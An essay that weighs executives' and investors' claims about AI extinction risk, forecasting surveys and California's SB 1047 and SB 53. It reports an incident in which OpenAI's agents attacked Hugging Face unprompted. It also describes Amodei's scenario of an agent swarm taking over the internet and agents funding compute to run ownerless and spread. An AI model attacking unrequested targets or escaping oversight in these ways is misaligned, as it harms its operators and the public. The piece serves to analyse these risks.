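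A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute showed that people can agree about what AI will be able to do and still disagree about how dangerous it will be. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them spend weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The two groups hardly differed on capabilities, with the typical sceptic giving a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans at all mental tasks by 2100 and the typical worried participant 88 percent. At the end of the project, the median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent among the sceptics and 20 percent among the worried group. Dividing each figure by the chance that such AI exists gives a rough idea of how dangerous each group thought it would be, about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the others. Because the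 disagreement is about danger rather than capabilities, even a perfect record of predicting benchmarks would not settle which group is right.

Huang and Hubinger may differ in the same way. In March 2024 Huang guessed that within five years AI would do well on any test people could give it. Many people who fear extinction expect progress about as fast. He seems to disagree with them about what such systems would do and whether engineers could keep them safe.

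The 2022 tournament gives more direct evidence. Its superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while its AI experts put it at 3 percent. Surveys of AI researchers produce higher figures still. When the institute checked the early results in 2025, it found no relation between how accurate people had been on near-term questions and how much long-term danger they expected. The superforecasters' errors about AI progress somewhat weaken their low estimate, since they may have overestimated how far away dangerous systems were, but the most worried participants were no more accurate.

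Forecasts of disaster are hard to score even when they include a date. Musk wrote in November 2014 that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, or ten at most. The ten years ended in 2024 without an AI catastrophe. Musk could reply that he had predicted only a risk, which can be real even when nothing happens.

Amodei gave the US Senate a more precise warning in July 2023. He said that a straightforward extrapolation to the systems of two or three years later suggested a substantial risk that AI could help many more people carry out large biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026 without such an attack, but his warning was about what AI would enable people to do, and Anthropic has since acted as if it were at least partly right. In May 2025 the company put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would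 give this kind of help. In September 2026 it reported blocking misuse, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC7. Outsiders can't check how much help the models would have given without the safeguards, and the people best placed to judge Amodei's prediction work for him or his competitors.

Reaching the end of 2030 safely would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate. His 10 percent comes to about 1 percent a year if the danger is spread evenly, which leaves about a 96 percent chance that the four years from the start of 2027 pass safely. If they do, a listener who began that period thinking Hubinger's figure and Huang's zero equally likely to be right should lower the chance that Hubinger is right only from 50 percent to about 49. If the danger grows as models improve, as most people who worry about it expect, four safe years would be even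 weaker evidence.

Amodei's warning about the internet has a much closer deadline, September 2027, but he wrote only that a takeover could happen by then, so the absence of one would not prove him wrong. Evaluators with full access to the laboratories could test the warning better by measuring, on isolated networks, how far a swarm of agents gets and how reliably the defences stop it.

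## Arguments about catastrophe and science

Nobody has a useful record of predicting AI catastrophes, so listeners also have to judge the arguments. Anyone can make a good argument, and people can turn out to be right even when their arguments were bad.

### Whether AI can want to kill anyone

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his venture firm a16z published in June 2023, is probably the best-known case that an investor has made against the fear of extinction. Its central argument runs roughly like this:

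1. Something can decide to kill people only if it has motives of its own.
2. Animals have motives because they evolved to compete for survival.
3. AI did not evolve and isn't alive. It is code that people build, own and control.
4. AI therefore has no motives, and fearing that it will decide to kill us makes no more sense than fearing a toaster.

Processes other than evolution can also produce behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a goal. A chess program isn't alive and presumably wants nothing, yet the best way to predict its next move is to assume that it is trying to win. Developers train AI agents to complete long tasks, and the training strengthens whatever behaviour gets the tasks done. Whether the resulting agent counts as having motives is a philosophical question whose answer would make little difference to anyone it harmed.

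A machine could wipe people out without deciding to kill them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two versions of this argument, from Bostrom and from Altman's blog. Altman thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference than malice, while pursuing some other goal that used the resources they live on.

Andreessen's claim that people control AI looks weaker than it did in 2023, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although OpenAI had not told them to. The claim also fits poorly with his prediction, later in the same essay, that AI will probably be "the control layer for everything in the world". If that prediction is right, losing control of AI would mean losing control of much else.

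He also argues that people panicked about electric light, cars, radio and the internet, and the world survived them all. His list leaves out warnings that proved correct, such as the one chemists gave in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which later measurements confirmed. No such list could include a technology that ended humanity, because nobody would be left to write it.

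*Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from the venture firm Point Nine, complains that Andreessen psychoanalysed worried people and hardly discussed the danger itself. That is mostly fair, but he did ask what would show that the fear was wrong and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near, which are good questions. Researchers can now partly answer them by measuring how well a model exploits software flaws and how often it evades the people watching it. If models kept getting more capable but gradually stopped evading the people watching them, the fear would look much less reasonable.

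He bases his optimism on the argument that more intelligent people do better in almost every area of life, so AI that adds to everyone's intelligence should make almost everything better. But some of the benefits of intelligence come from outdoing other people, such as getting a job that someone else wanted, and those benefits disappear when everybody has the same help.

Andreessen is right that there is no reason to expect hatred or revenge from a machine, and that films are a poor guide. People who fear extinction still have to explain how ordinary training could produce a system that pursues a harmful aim and can avoid being stopped.

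### Huang's zero and the comparison with cars

Jensen Huang's figure of 0 percent for the end of the world by 2030 is too strong if he meant it literally. No evidence can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. He probably meant that the chance is too small to think about, and some skilled forecasters would nearly agree. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and only part of that risk would fall before 2031. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is worth thinking about, because it amounts to about eight million expected deaths.

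Huang has a better point about evidence. When the journalist Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of causing societal collapse, Huang replied that no research supported the figure and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had given it. Hinton largely agrees. He told CNN in August that such estimates were a "wild guess", as Scribner reported. But no research supports an estimate of zero either, and the lack of a measurement is no reason to choose the lowest number.

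The best scientific support for Huang concerns current AI systems. Scribner (2026) writes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the International AI Safety Report of 2026, a review of the research for governments, found that current systems could not cause a loss of control. Huang's claim extends to 2030, so it also covers systems that nobody has built yet.

Huang also told Klein that the "track record" of AI doomers was horrible. No one could confirm a prediction of human extinction after it came true, so the doomers' smaller predictions are a fairer test. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI systems would pursue tasks in ways nobody intended, and the Hugging Face attack was a clear example.

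Hong reported that at a G20 event in September, Huang compared AI with cars, which became safer as they advanced. The US road death rate did fall, from about 24 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to a little over one now. But engineers, doctors and governments achieved this by studying crashes, which were frequent and individually small, and more than three million Americans died while they learned. Cars also changed slowly enough that lessons from one year still applied to the next year's models.

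The comparison with cars applies only to faults that people survive and can study, such as those in Musk's early rockets. Huang and the people he criticises disagree about whether faults in stronger AI systems will be like that, and they can't settle the question from the history of cars.

Huang, Altman and Amodei all seem to accept that nobody should run a system that nobody can control, but they disagree about whether such a system is coming. Huang told Klein that if the labs insist they can't control their products, "we have to shut the labs down", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*. Altman and Amodei worry that control won't keep up with what they will soon be able to build. They haven't said that they can't control what they sell today, so Huang's remark doesn't catch them in a contradiction. OpenAI did stop some work because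 of this worry, pausing parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

### A swarm that takes over the internet

Dario Amodei's warning is more specific than anything in Andreessen or Huang, so it is easier to examine. The argument can be put in four steps:

1. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
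2. Models are improving quickly, partly because AI now helps to build its successors.
3. Within six to twelve months, such a swarm might therefore be able to take over the internet.
4. So much depends on the internet that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

In an essay that Axios quoted, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, imagined how agents might keep running without an owner by earning money, buying their own computing power and spreading across networks, like "autonomous digital corporations".

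The best objection is that a runaway swarm of AI models is much easier to find and switch off than a worm, because the models are so much larger. The Slammer worm of 2003, a self-copying program of only 376 bytes, infected some 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. A frontier model takes up hundreds of gigabytes or more and runs on racks of specialised chips, so it can't copy itself onto a laptop or a home router.

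But the swarm could stay on its developer's servers, or on rented ones, and send out small programs that spread. The developer could then shut it down if somebody noticed in time. OpenAI did not connect the July attack to its own models until days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did about \$10 billion of damage, by an American government estimate. Amodei's scenario would be at least 20 times as costly. Typical expert forecasts are much milder. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predicted that cybercrime losses by 2031 would be about 52 percent higher if AI progressed rapidly than if it progressed slowly. These are mid-range expectations, so they don't rule out a small chance of something far worse.

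A larger panel, the 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was more pessimistic. They rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. Weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10 percent even assuming people took practical precautions. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in losses, so Amodei's swarm would count as one.

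These figures are hard to take at face value. If each of 18 independent risks had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. The risks overlap, which lowers that chance. The threshold of \$100 billion in losses is also only about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so many of the experts may have had in mind an expensive disaster that most people would live through.

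The evidence that agents will attack without instructions is solid, and the damage Amodei describes is realistic. The date is the weakest part of his argument, because it depends on how fast defenders improve as well as on how fast models do. But Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, shares his sense of urgency and now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

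### Musk's odds and his curious machine

Elon Musk has given estimates of the risk from AI more often than reasons for them. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 percent and said that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton. By February 2025 his estimate was 20 percent. Musk partly took his figure from Hinton, a Nobel laureate who calls his own figure a guess, so people who hear it from both men may mistake it for two independent opinions.

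Other leaders' figures are also hard to trace to a calculation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) records that Amodei has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". That could include disasters that most people survive, so his figure isn't directly comparable with Musk's. Figures like these show how worried a person is, but too roughly for the difference between 15 and 20 percent to be meaningful.

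When Musk launched his company xAI in July 2023, he argued that an AI that is as curious as possible about the universe would want to preserve humanity, because people are more interesting than their absence. But scientists find mice interesting and keep them in cages. A curious AI might keep only a few people to study, or only records of them. The argument also assumes that developers can give an AI a chosen aim and make it last, a problem alignment researchers have not solved. If developers could do that reliably, they could presumably give an AI concern for people directly instead of curiosity.

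### What AI researchers think

Surveys of AI researchers provide a comparison for these executives' estimates. The best known is a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. One version of the question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Musk's estimate of 20 percent is four times the median but near the mean. At least half of the respondents gave 5 percent or more, compared with Huang's zero.

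Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the wording of the survey's question encouraged alarming answers. Wording certainly affected other parts of the survey. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2116. Those two events should come fairly close together, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had not thought the matter through. Grace replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, arguing that people had underrated the survey's methods because of misunderstandings. Better methods would remove biases in who answers, but they would not help where respondents had not formed an opinion.

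*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still used the 2023 survey figures as its human benchmark, although the models those figures were about had been replaced. The study asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. Asking them to reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Since the models learned from human writing, including a good deal about this survey, their 10 percent estimate adds little independent evidence.

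Later surveys mostly asked about other topics. Tech Brew (2025) reported that University College London surveyed thousands of researchers in the summer of 2024. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a much smaller group at frontier developers and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Sandle (2026) described the newest survey on 7 November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

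| Reported by | When researchers answered | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Brew | Summer 2024 | 4,260 | 54% saw more benefits than risks, 33% about equal, 9% more risks |
| Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | 25 | 20 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks |
| Sandle | Reported November 2026 | Not stated | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development |

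The results are less contradictory than they look. The London team also asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and concluded in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it was not extinction. But a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance, expect more good than harm, and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Wanting to slow down also doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks catastrophe is, since someone who puts the danger at 1 percent may think that is reason enough.

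Survey results depend as much on who answers as on the question. When an audience at Harvard University answered a version of the 2023 question before a public event on AI risk, the mean answer was 50.5 percent. People who attend such events are more worried than most. Petitions have a similar limitation. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 petition for tools to slow automated AI research, has signatures from 1,171 employees of frontier companies. The signatures show that concern is common inside those companies, but not how many colleagues read the petition and declined to sign.

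Surveys can establish what researchers believe, and they refute one of Andreessen's claims, that fear of AI is a cult that has pulled in some industry experts. The median author at the main AI conferences gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance, so the concern is too common among researchers to be called a cult.

Surveys can't show whether the researchers are right, because researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, and so may share a mistake. Most also know much more about building models than about epidemics or power grids. Field and colleagues found that university researchers were more sceptical than laboratory staff that automated research would make progress explode. Counting opinions can't show whether this is because the staff know more or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to take jobs at laboratories.

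### How executives write about AI

The arguments of four famous men may not be typical of technology executives and investors. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) looked for broader patterns in how AI executives and investors write. He included the chief executives and chief technology officers of the five largest generative AI companies and of Nvidia, and the managing partners of leading venture firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He then added Musk and Mark Zuckerberg because of their influence, bringing the list to 19 people.

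He analysed only seven of the 19. He looked for essays, opinion articles and book chapters of at least 750 words published since 2017, found 32, and kept two from each of the seven people who had written the most. This excluded Musk, Huang and Hassabis, so the study covers Andreessen, Amodei and Altman but not the other two people whose arguments appear above.

Pérez-Urbina labelled individual sentences in the 14 texts. Some labels marked excessive trust in technology, such as a promise of utopia, and others marked caution, such as admitting a risk or proposing a non-technological remedy. He gave the stronger kinds of sentence double weight, adjusted for length, and subtracted the caution score from the trust score.

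The typical text leaned moderately towards trust in technology, but the range was wide. Andreessen's two texts were among the most one-sided, and a 2023 speech by Amodei was the most critical. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of a wonderful future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. All except Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* acknowledged some risk, then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

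The scoring is a poor measure of how well these people argue. It counts a sentence that refutes a concern or proposes a technical remedy as trust in technology, even if the refutation is correct or the remedy would work. An author who answered every objection soundly would therefore look more dogmatic than one who answered none. Pérez-Urbina also appears to have done the labelling alone. He acknowledges that, with only two texts per author, a change of audience can look like a change of mind.

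Eighteen of the 19 did not sign the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, and Pérez-Urbina takes this as a sign that they rejected the prevailing concern with safety. This inference is weaker still. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the statement on extinction two months later, so they evidently objected to the pause rather than the concern.

### Breakthroughs by chatbot and by proof

Many of the benefits that technology executives and investors promise from AI are scientific. Andreessen expects AI to help produce new medicines, answers to climate change and the means to reach the stars. Business leaders have also begun to describe discoveries of their own. In July 2025 Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber, said on the podcast *All-In* that he had been exploring the edge of quantum physics in conversations with chatbots. He called this "vibe physics" and said he had come close to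 some interesting breakthroughs.

Kalanick was right that chatbots would soon contribute to research, as they did in mathematics within months, but he had much weaker grounds for claiming to be close to a breakthrough in physics himself. Judging that an idea is nearly a breakthrough requires knowing what physicists have already tried and why it failed, and Kalanick had no research training in the subject. The chatbots could not make up for that, because models of the time readily described users' ideas as promising. He offered no equation or prediction that a physicist could test, so his claim could not be shown to be wrong.

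Sixteen months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). This was a much larger claim than the earlier one, but nobody had to take it on trust, even though Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to want it to be true and hardly any mathematician could have read the 17-million-line proof.

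Nobody had to read them, because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something already proved. A fairly small program does the checking, and it would have accepted the same file from Kalanick. People still have to confirm that the opening definitions and the final statement express the Riemann hypothesis, and that the author has not added an extra assumption, but a specialist can do this quickly. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

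Most scientific claims fall somewhere between these cases. If an executive says that an AI-designed drug works, a clinical trial can show whether it does, but the trial takes years. His reputation matters only until the results arrive, because people have to decide in the meantime whether to believe him.

Neither proof nor experiment can settle claims about AI catastrophe. A proof that a future AI system is safe would need exact definitions of "harm" and "control", and an exact description of a machine that nobody has built. A full experiment would risk causing the disaster. Researchers can check some of the premises, such as whether training gives models unintended aims, or whether AI agents find software flaws faster than defenders repair them. Estimating the probability of extinction from those results still takes judgment, so the competence and motives of the person judging matter more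 than they would for a proof that a computer can check.

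## Claims about regulation

Executives know roughly what a safety rule would cost their companies and whether their engineers could implement it. They also know better than any lawyer whether they would withhold a product from a state with a strict law. They learn much less from their work about how a court would interpret that law, how often a prosecutor would use it, or whether it would make the public safer.

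Even an executive's statement about his own company's plans can be a bargaining move. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI law but would stop operating there if it couldn't. Two days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. His first statement was a poor guide to the company's intentions, even though he was in a position to know them.

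A California bill called SB 1047 offers a good test, because founders and investors made specific claims about a text that anyone can check.

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Legislators rewrote parts of it several times before passing it in August, so some claims were true of one version and false of another.

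Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a company had a developer's duties only if it trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above \$100 million, or fine-tuned (further trained) such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above \$10 million. The covered models would be larger and more expensive than the most powerful ones then in existence, according to The Nation (2024).

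The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least \$500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build a way to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol with a testing procedure. It then had to test the model and could not release it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Each year it had to hire an outside auditor and send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them.

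The penalties were civil. If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with \$100 million of computing power, the maximum was \$10 million for a first violation and \$30 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

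The California Legislature's April draft (2024) had been tougher in several ways.

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or as capable as such a model would be in 2024, at any cost | Over 10^26 operations and \$100 million, or fine-tuning above the lower limits |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks |
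| Annual statement | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no mention of perjury |
| Shutdown | All copies on machines in the control of "a person" | Models and copies that the developer controls |
| Civil penalty | Available for any violation | Available only after harm or an imminent threat |

### Whether developers could go to jail

In June 2024, Y Combinator, Altman's former firm, organised a letter in which more than 140 founders warned that California's AI safety bill "could gravely harm" the state's ability to keep its AI talent (Geek News Central, 2024). They also warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, 2024).

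This claim was false even under the April draft. Company officers did have to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but in California perjury requires willfully stating something one knows to be false. A founder who had failed to foresee some misuse would not have committed perjury. The draft also protected developers who honestly but mistakenly concluded that a model was exempt from most duties, as long as they reported the error and stopped running the model until they complied.

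Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a more careful version of the claim. In its introduction to an interview with one of its partners, the firm wrote that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the proposed regulator could land a developer in jail. That was true if the misrepresentation was deliberate. Replying to Wiener in August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) granted that perjury requires a person to know the relevant facts, but argued that officers would still have to make judgment calls about vague risks and could be prosecuted for leaving out "some dire consequence, regardless of likelihood".

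The firm's chief legal officer signed that letter, so its legal arguments came from a lawyer rather than an investor. Some of them were reasonable predictions. Companies would probably have listed every conceivable risk to protect themselves, and the letter cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions when disclosures grew too long. Brookings acknowledged another concern, that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the clause, but noted that prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury and win even fewer convictions.

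In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the industry group Chamber of Progress suggested that a developer might face a perjury investigation if a criminal wrote his own malicious code but used the developer's AI to compose the email that delivered it. But a developer who made an honest statement would not have lied just because a customer committed a crime.

Legislators removed the perjury clause in August but left in place the state's ordinary civil liability for lying in official documents. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, which fiercely opposed the bill, acknowledged that this was a real improvement but said the fines would still bankrupt any individual or small company. The largest fines applied only to developers who had spent millions on computing power, so few individuals or small companies could have incurred them. On 12 September, after the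 threat of jail had been removed, the National Venture Capital Association asked the governor to veto the bill (NVCA (2024)), so investors evidently had other reasons to oppose it.

### Start-ups, shutdowns and open models

Investors' most persistent complaint was that the bill would burden start-ups. This was a fair reading of the April draft, because it covered any model that performed about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. Training methods improve quickly, so within a few years a small company might have reached that level cheaply. Legislators responded by adding the \$100 million minimum.

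Andreessen Horowitz made the point again in August, with weaker arguments. It called the bill's \$100 million minimum for training costs "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that. But a company can raise that much without spending it all on training one model. The firm also predicted that computing would become so cheap that the bill would soon cover many start-ups. But because the minimum was set in dollars, cheaper computing would have let start-ups do more training without reaching it.

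The firm was right about one detail. Wiener had said that the bill applied only to models that cost over \$100 million, but the version then under debate also covered fine-tuning above 3 × 10^25 operations, with no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost \$100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about \$30 million, so in practice the bill would not have covered ordinary start-ups. The final text added a minimum cost of \$10 million. The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, but the final text put a developer's duties only on those who trained or fine-tuned a model above the bill's limits.

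The shutdown requirement worried people who publish open models, which anyone can download, copy and change. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it would kill open-source AI, because developers can't switch off copies on other people's machines. Wiener replied that the duty covered only models within a developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the text applied this limit to copies and modified versions but not to the original model. This criticism was fair and improved the text. Brookings considered the wording ambiguous, and the final amendments added the missing words.

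Li and other critics also said that developers would have to predict every possible use of a model, or prove that it was safe. In its own letter, Andreessen Horowitz quoted the draft's statement that "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty, but argued that nobody could tell what the phrase did mean. Legislators then switched to "reasonable care", a standard that courts have applied for centuries. Brookings thought this probably made the bill less rigorous but the legal position more certain.

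Lawyers disagreed about how much the bill added to existing law. Brookings argued that developers already owed the public reasonable care, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had argued in its August letter that contracts usually block negligence claims over software. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the firm cited a California case about purely financial losses between parties to a contract, while the bill mainly concerned deaths and destruction affecting people who might never have signed one.

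Investors had some evidence about how companies might respond. The August letter noted that Apple and Meta had just announced they would withhold AI products from Europe because of its rules. That month Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, gave Wiener a similar prediction, that companies would leave California or withhold models from it (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Withholding products was plausible, but leaving would have achieved less because, as The Nation pointed out, the bill applied to anyone doing business in the state.

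Opponents also chose which provisions to discuss. Local News Matters (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little in their lengthy letters to legislators about the bill's protections for employees who reported dangers.

### Testing the supporters

Elon Musk endorsed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on X in August 2024, though he called it a tough call. He said he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years, but his well-known warnings date from 2014. He argued that California should regulate AI like any other product that could endanger the public. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether SB 1047 was a good bill, and he didn't discuss any of its provisions.

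Amodei gave a more useful opinion. Anthropic had asked for several changes, including the one that limited penalties before any harm had occurred. After the amendments, he told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Anthropic already had a written safety protocol, so he knew from experience roughly what one costs to produce and follow. He had no comparable basis for estimating the public benefit, so his hedge was appropriate.

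The bill's defenders also simplified it. Brookings, which catalogued errors by the bill's opponents, wrote that the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm was imminent or had happened. The final text put roughly that limit on the largest civil penalties, but not on injunctions, which it listed separately.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. According to *Lies and deception*, an essay by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the company's letter made few arguments of its own and cited opposition from members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Pelosi had relied partly on Li, and on colleagues who had repeated false claims about the bill. A reader who counted Li, Pelosi and OpenAI as three independent critics would have overestimated how many people had checked the bill's text.

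In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the break-in for about a month before it told Australia. SB 1047 would have required a report to California's attorney general within 72 hours if the break-in "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, though lawyers could have argued at length about whether it did. The requirement would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI noticed the break-in.

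### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed the final bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. His stated reason was nearly the opposite of that of investors, who had mostly complained that the bill would reach too many small developers.

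Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, noted that Newsom did not deny in his veto message that the bill was a serious attempt to set mandatory rules for the most powerful models. Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend an approach. The group included Li and Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge of California's supreme court. In their June 2025 report, they emphasised transparency, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

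Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above \$500 million, which must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report dangers. The law does not require a shutdown switch or an outside audit, and the maximum penalty is \$1 million per violation.

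### How the investors' predictions have held up

Nobody can check what SB 1047 would have done, because it never took effect. SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a partial test of the broader claim that a state safety law would drive AI companies out of California.

In 2023 Bay Area companies raised more than \$27 billion, over half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic alone raised \$30 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic are still based in San Francisco. This is good evidence against an exodus of large companies, but very large deals can obscure difficulties at small companies. SB 53 also lacks the audits and heavy penalties that investors had objected to.

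The evidence on jobs is even less conclusive. Andreessen Horowitz had pointed out that San Francisco and San Jose lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023, and blamed California's reputation for strict regulation. But technology companies across the country were cutting staff then, after overhiring during the pandemic. Any effect of SB 53 would be just as hard to separate from the AI boom that followed.

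Investors also warned that the bill would help China by weakening American open models. They were right that China was catching up, and in 2025 Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba overtook American developers of open models. SB 1047 can't have caused this, since Newsom had vetoed it. Because of the veto, it remains unknown whether the bill would have made matters worse, or whether Kokotajlo, who supported it, was right to predict that it would not stifle AI.

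### Altman proposes a licence

SB 1047 was milder than a plan Altman had described to the US Senate a year earlier. On 16 May 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham asked him whether companies should need a licence to build powerful AI, as they do to build a nuclear power plant. Altman agreed that they should, and that the licensing agency should be able to revoke it. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he had been slightly less strict, asking the government to consider licensing or registration.

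Senator John Kennedy then invited each witness to propose two or three reforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Altman listed three:

1. a new agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities";
2. safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape;
3. audits by independent experts.

Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job," and offered to recommend other people. He did not say whether he was qualified. Kennedy did not distinguish between knowing which tests a model should face and knowing how to run a public agency.

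Altman was more open about the limits of his expertise on other subjects. He started to say that the right of injured users to sue was beyond his legal expertise, and he called both warfare and privacy law "very far out of my area of expertise". He gave no such warning about licensing, although designing a licence also takes legal and administrative knowledge. He was better qualified to answer when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the rules should cover. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest, but looking for dangerous abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents, would be more accurate. He wanted to leave start-ups and open models largely alone.

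The other witnesses didn't all agree. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, favoured reviews like those the US government requires for new medicines, but said twice that he was not an expert on this. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted the government to regulate particular uses of AI. Later, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and other scholars of law and computer science argued that licensing and audits could both fail if regulators lacked the necessary expertise and agreed-upon standards.

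In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which included a computing-power threshold, safety tests and independent audits, but no licence. The company could consistently support a federal scheme and oppose a state one, but the bill required less than OpenAI's chief executive had proposed in 2023.

### Two years later

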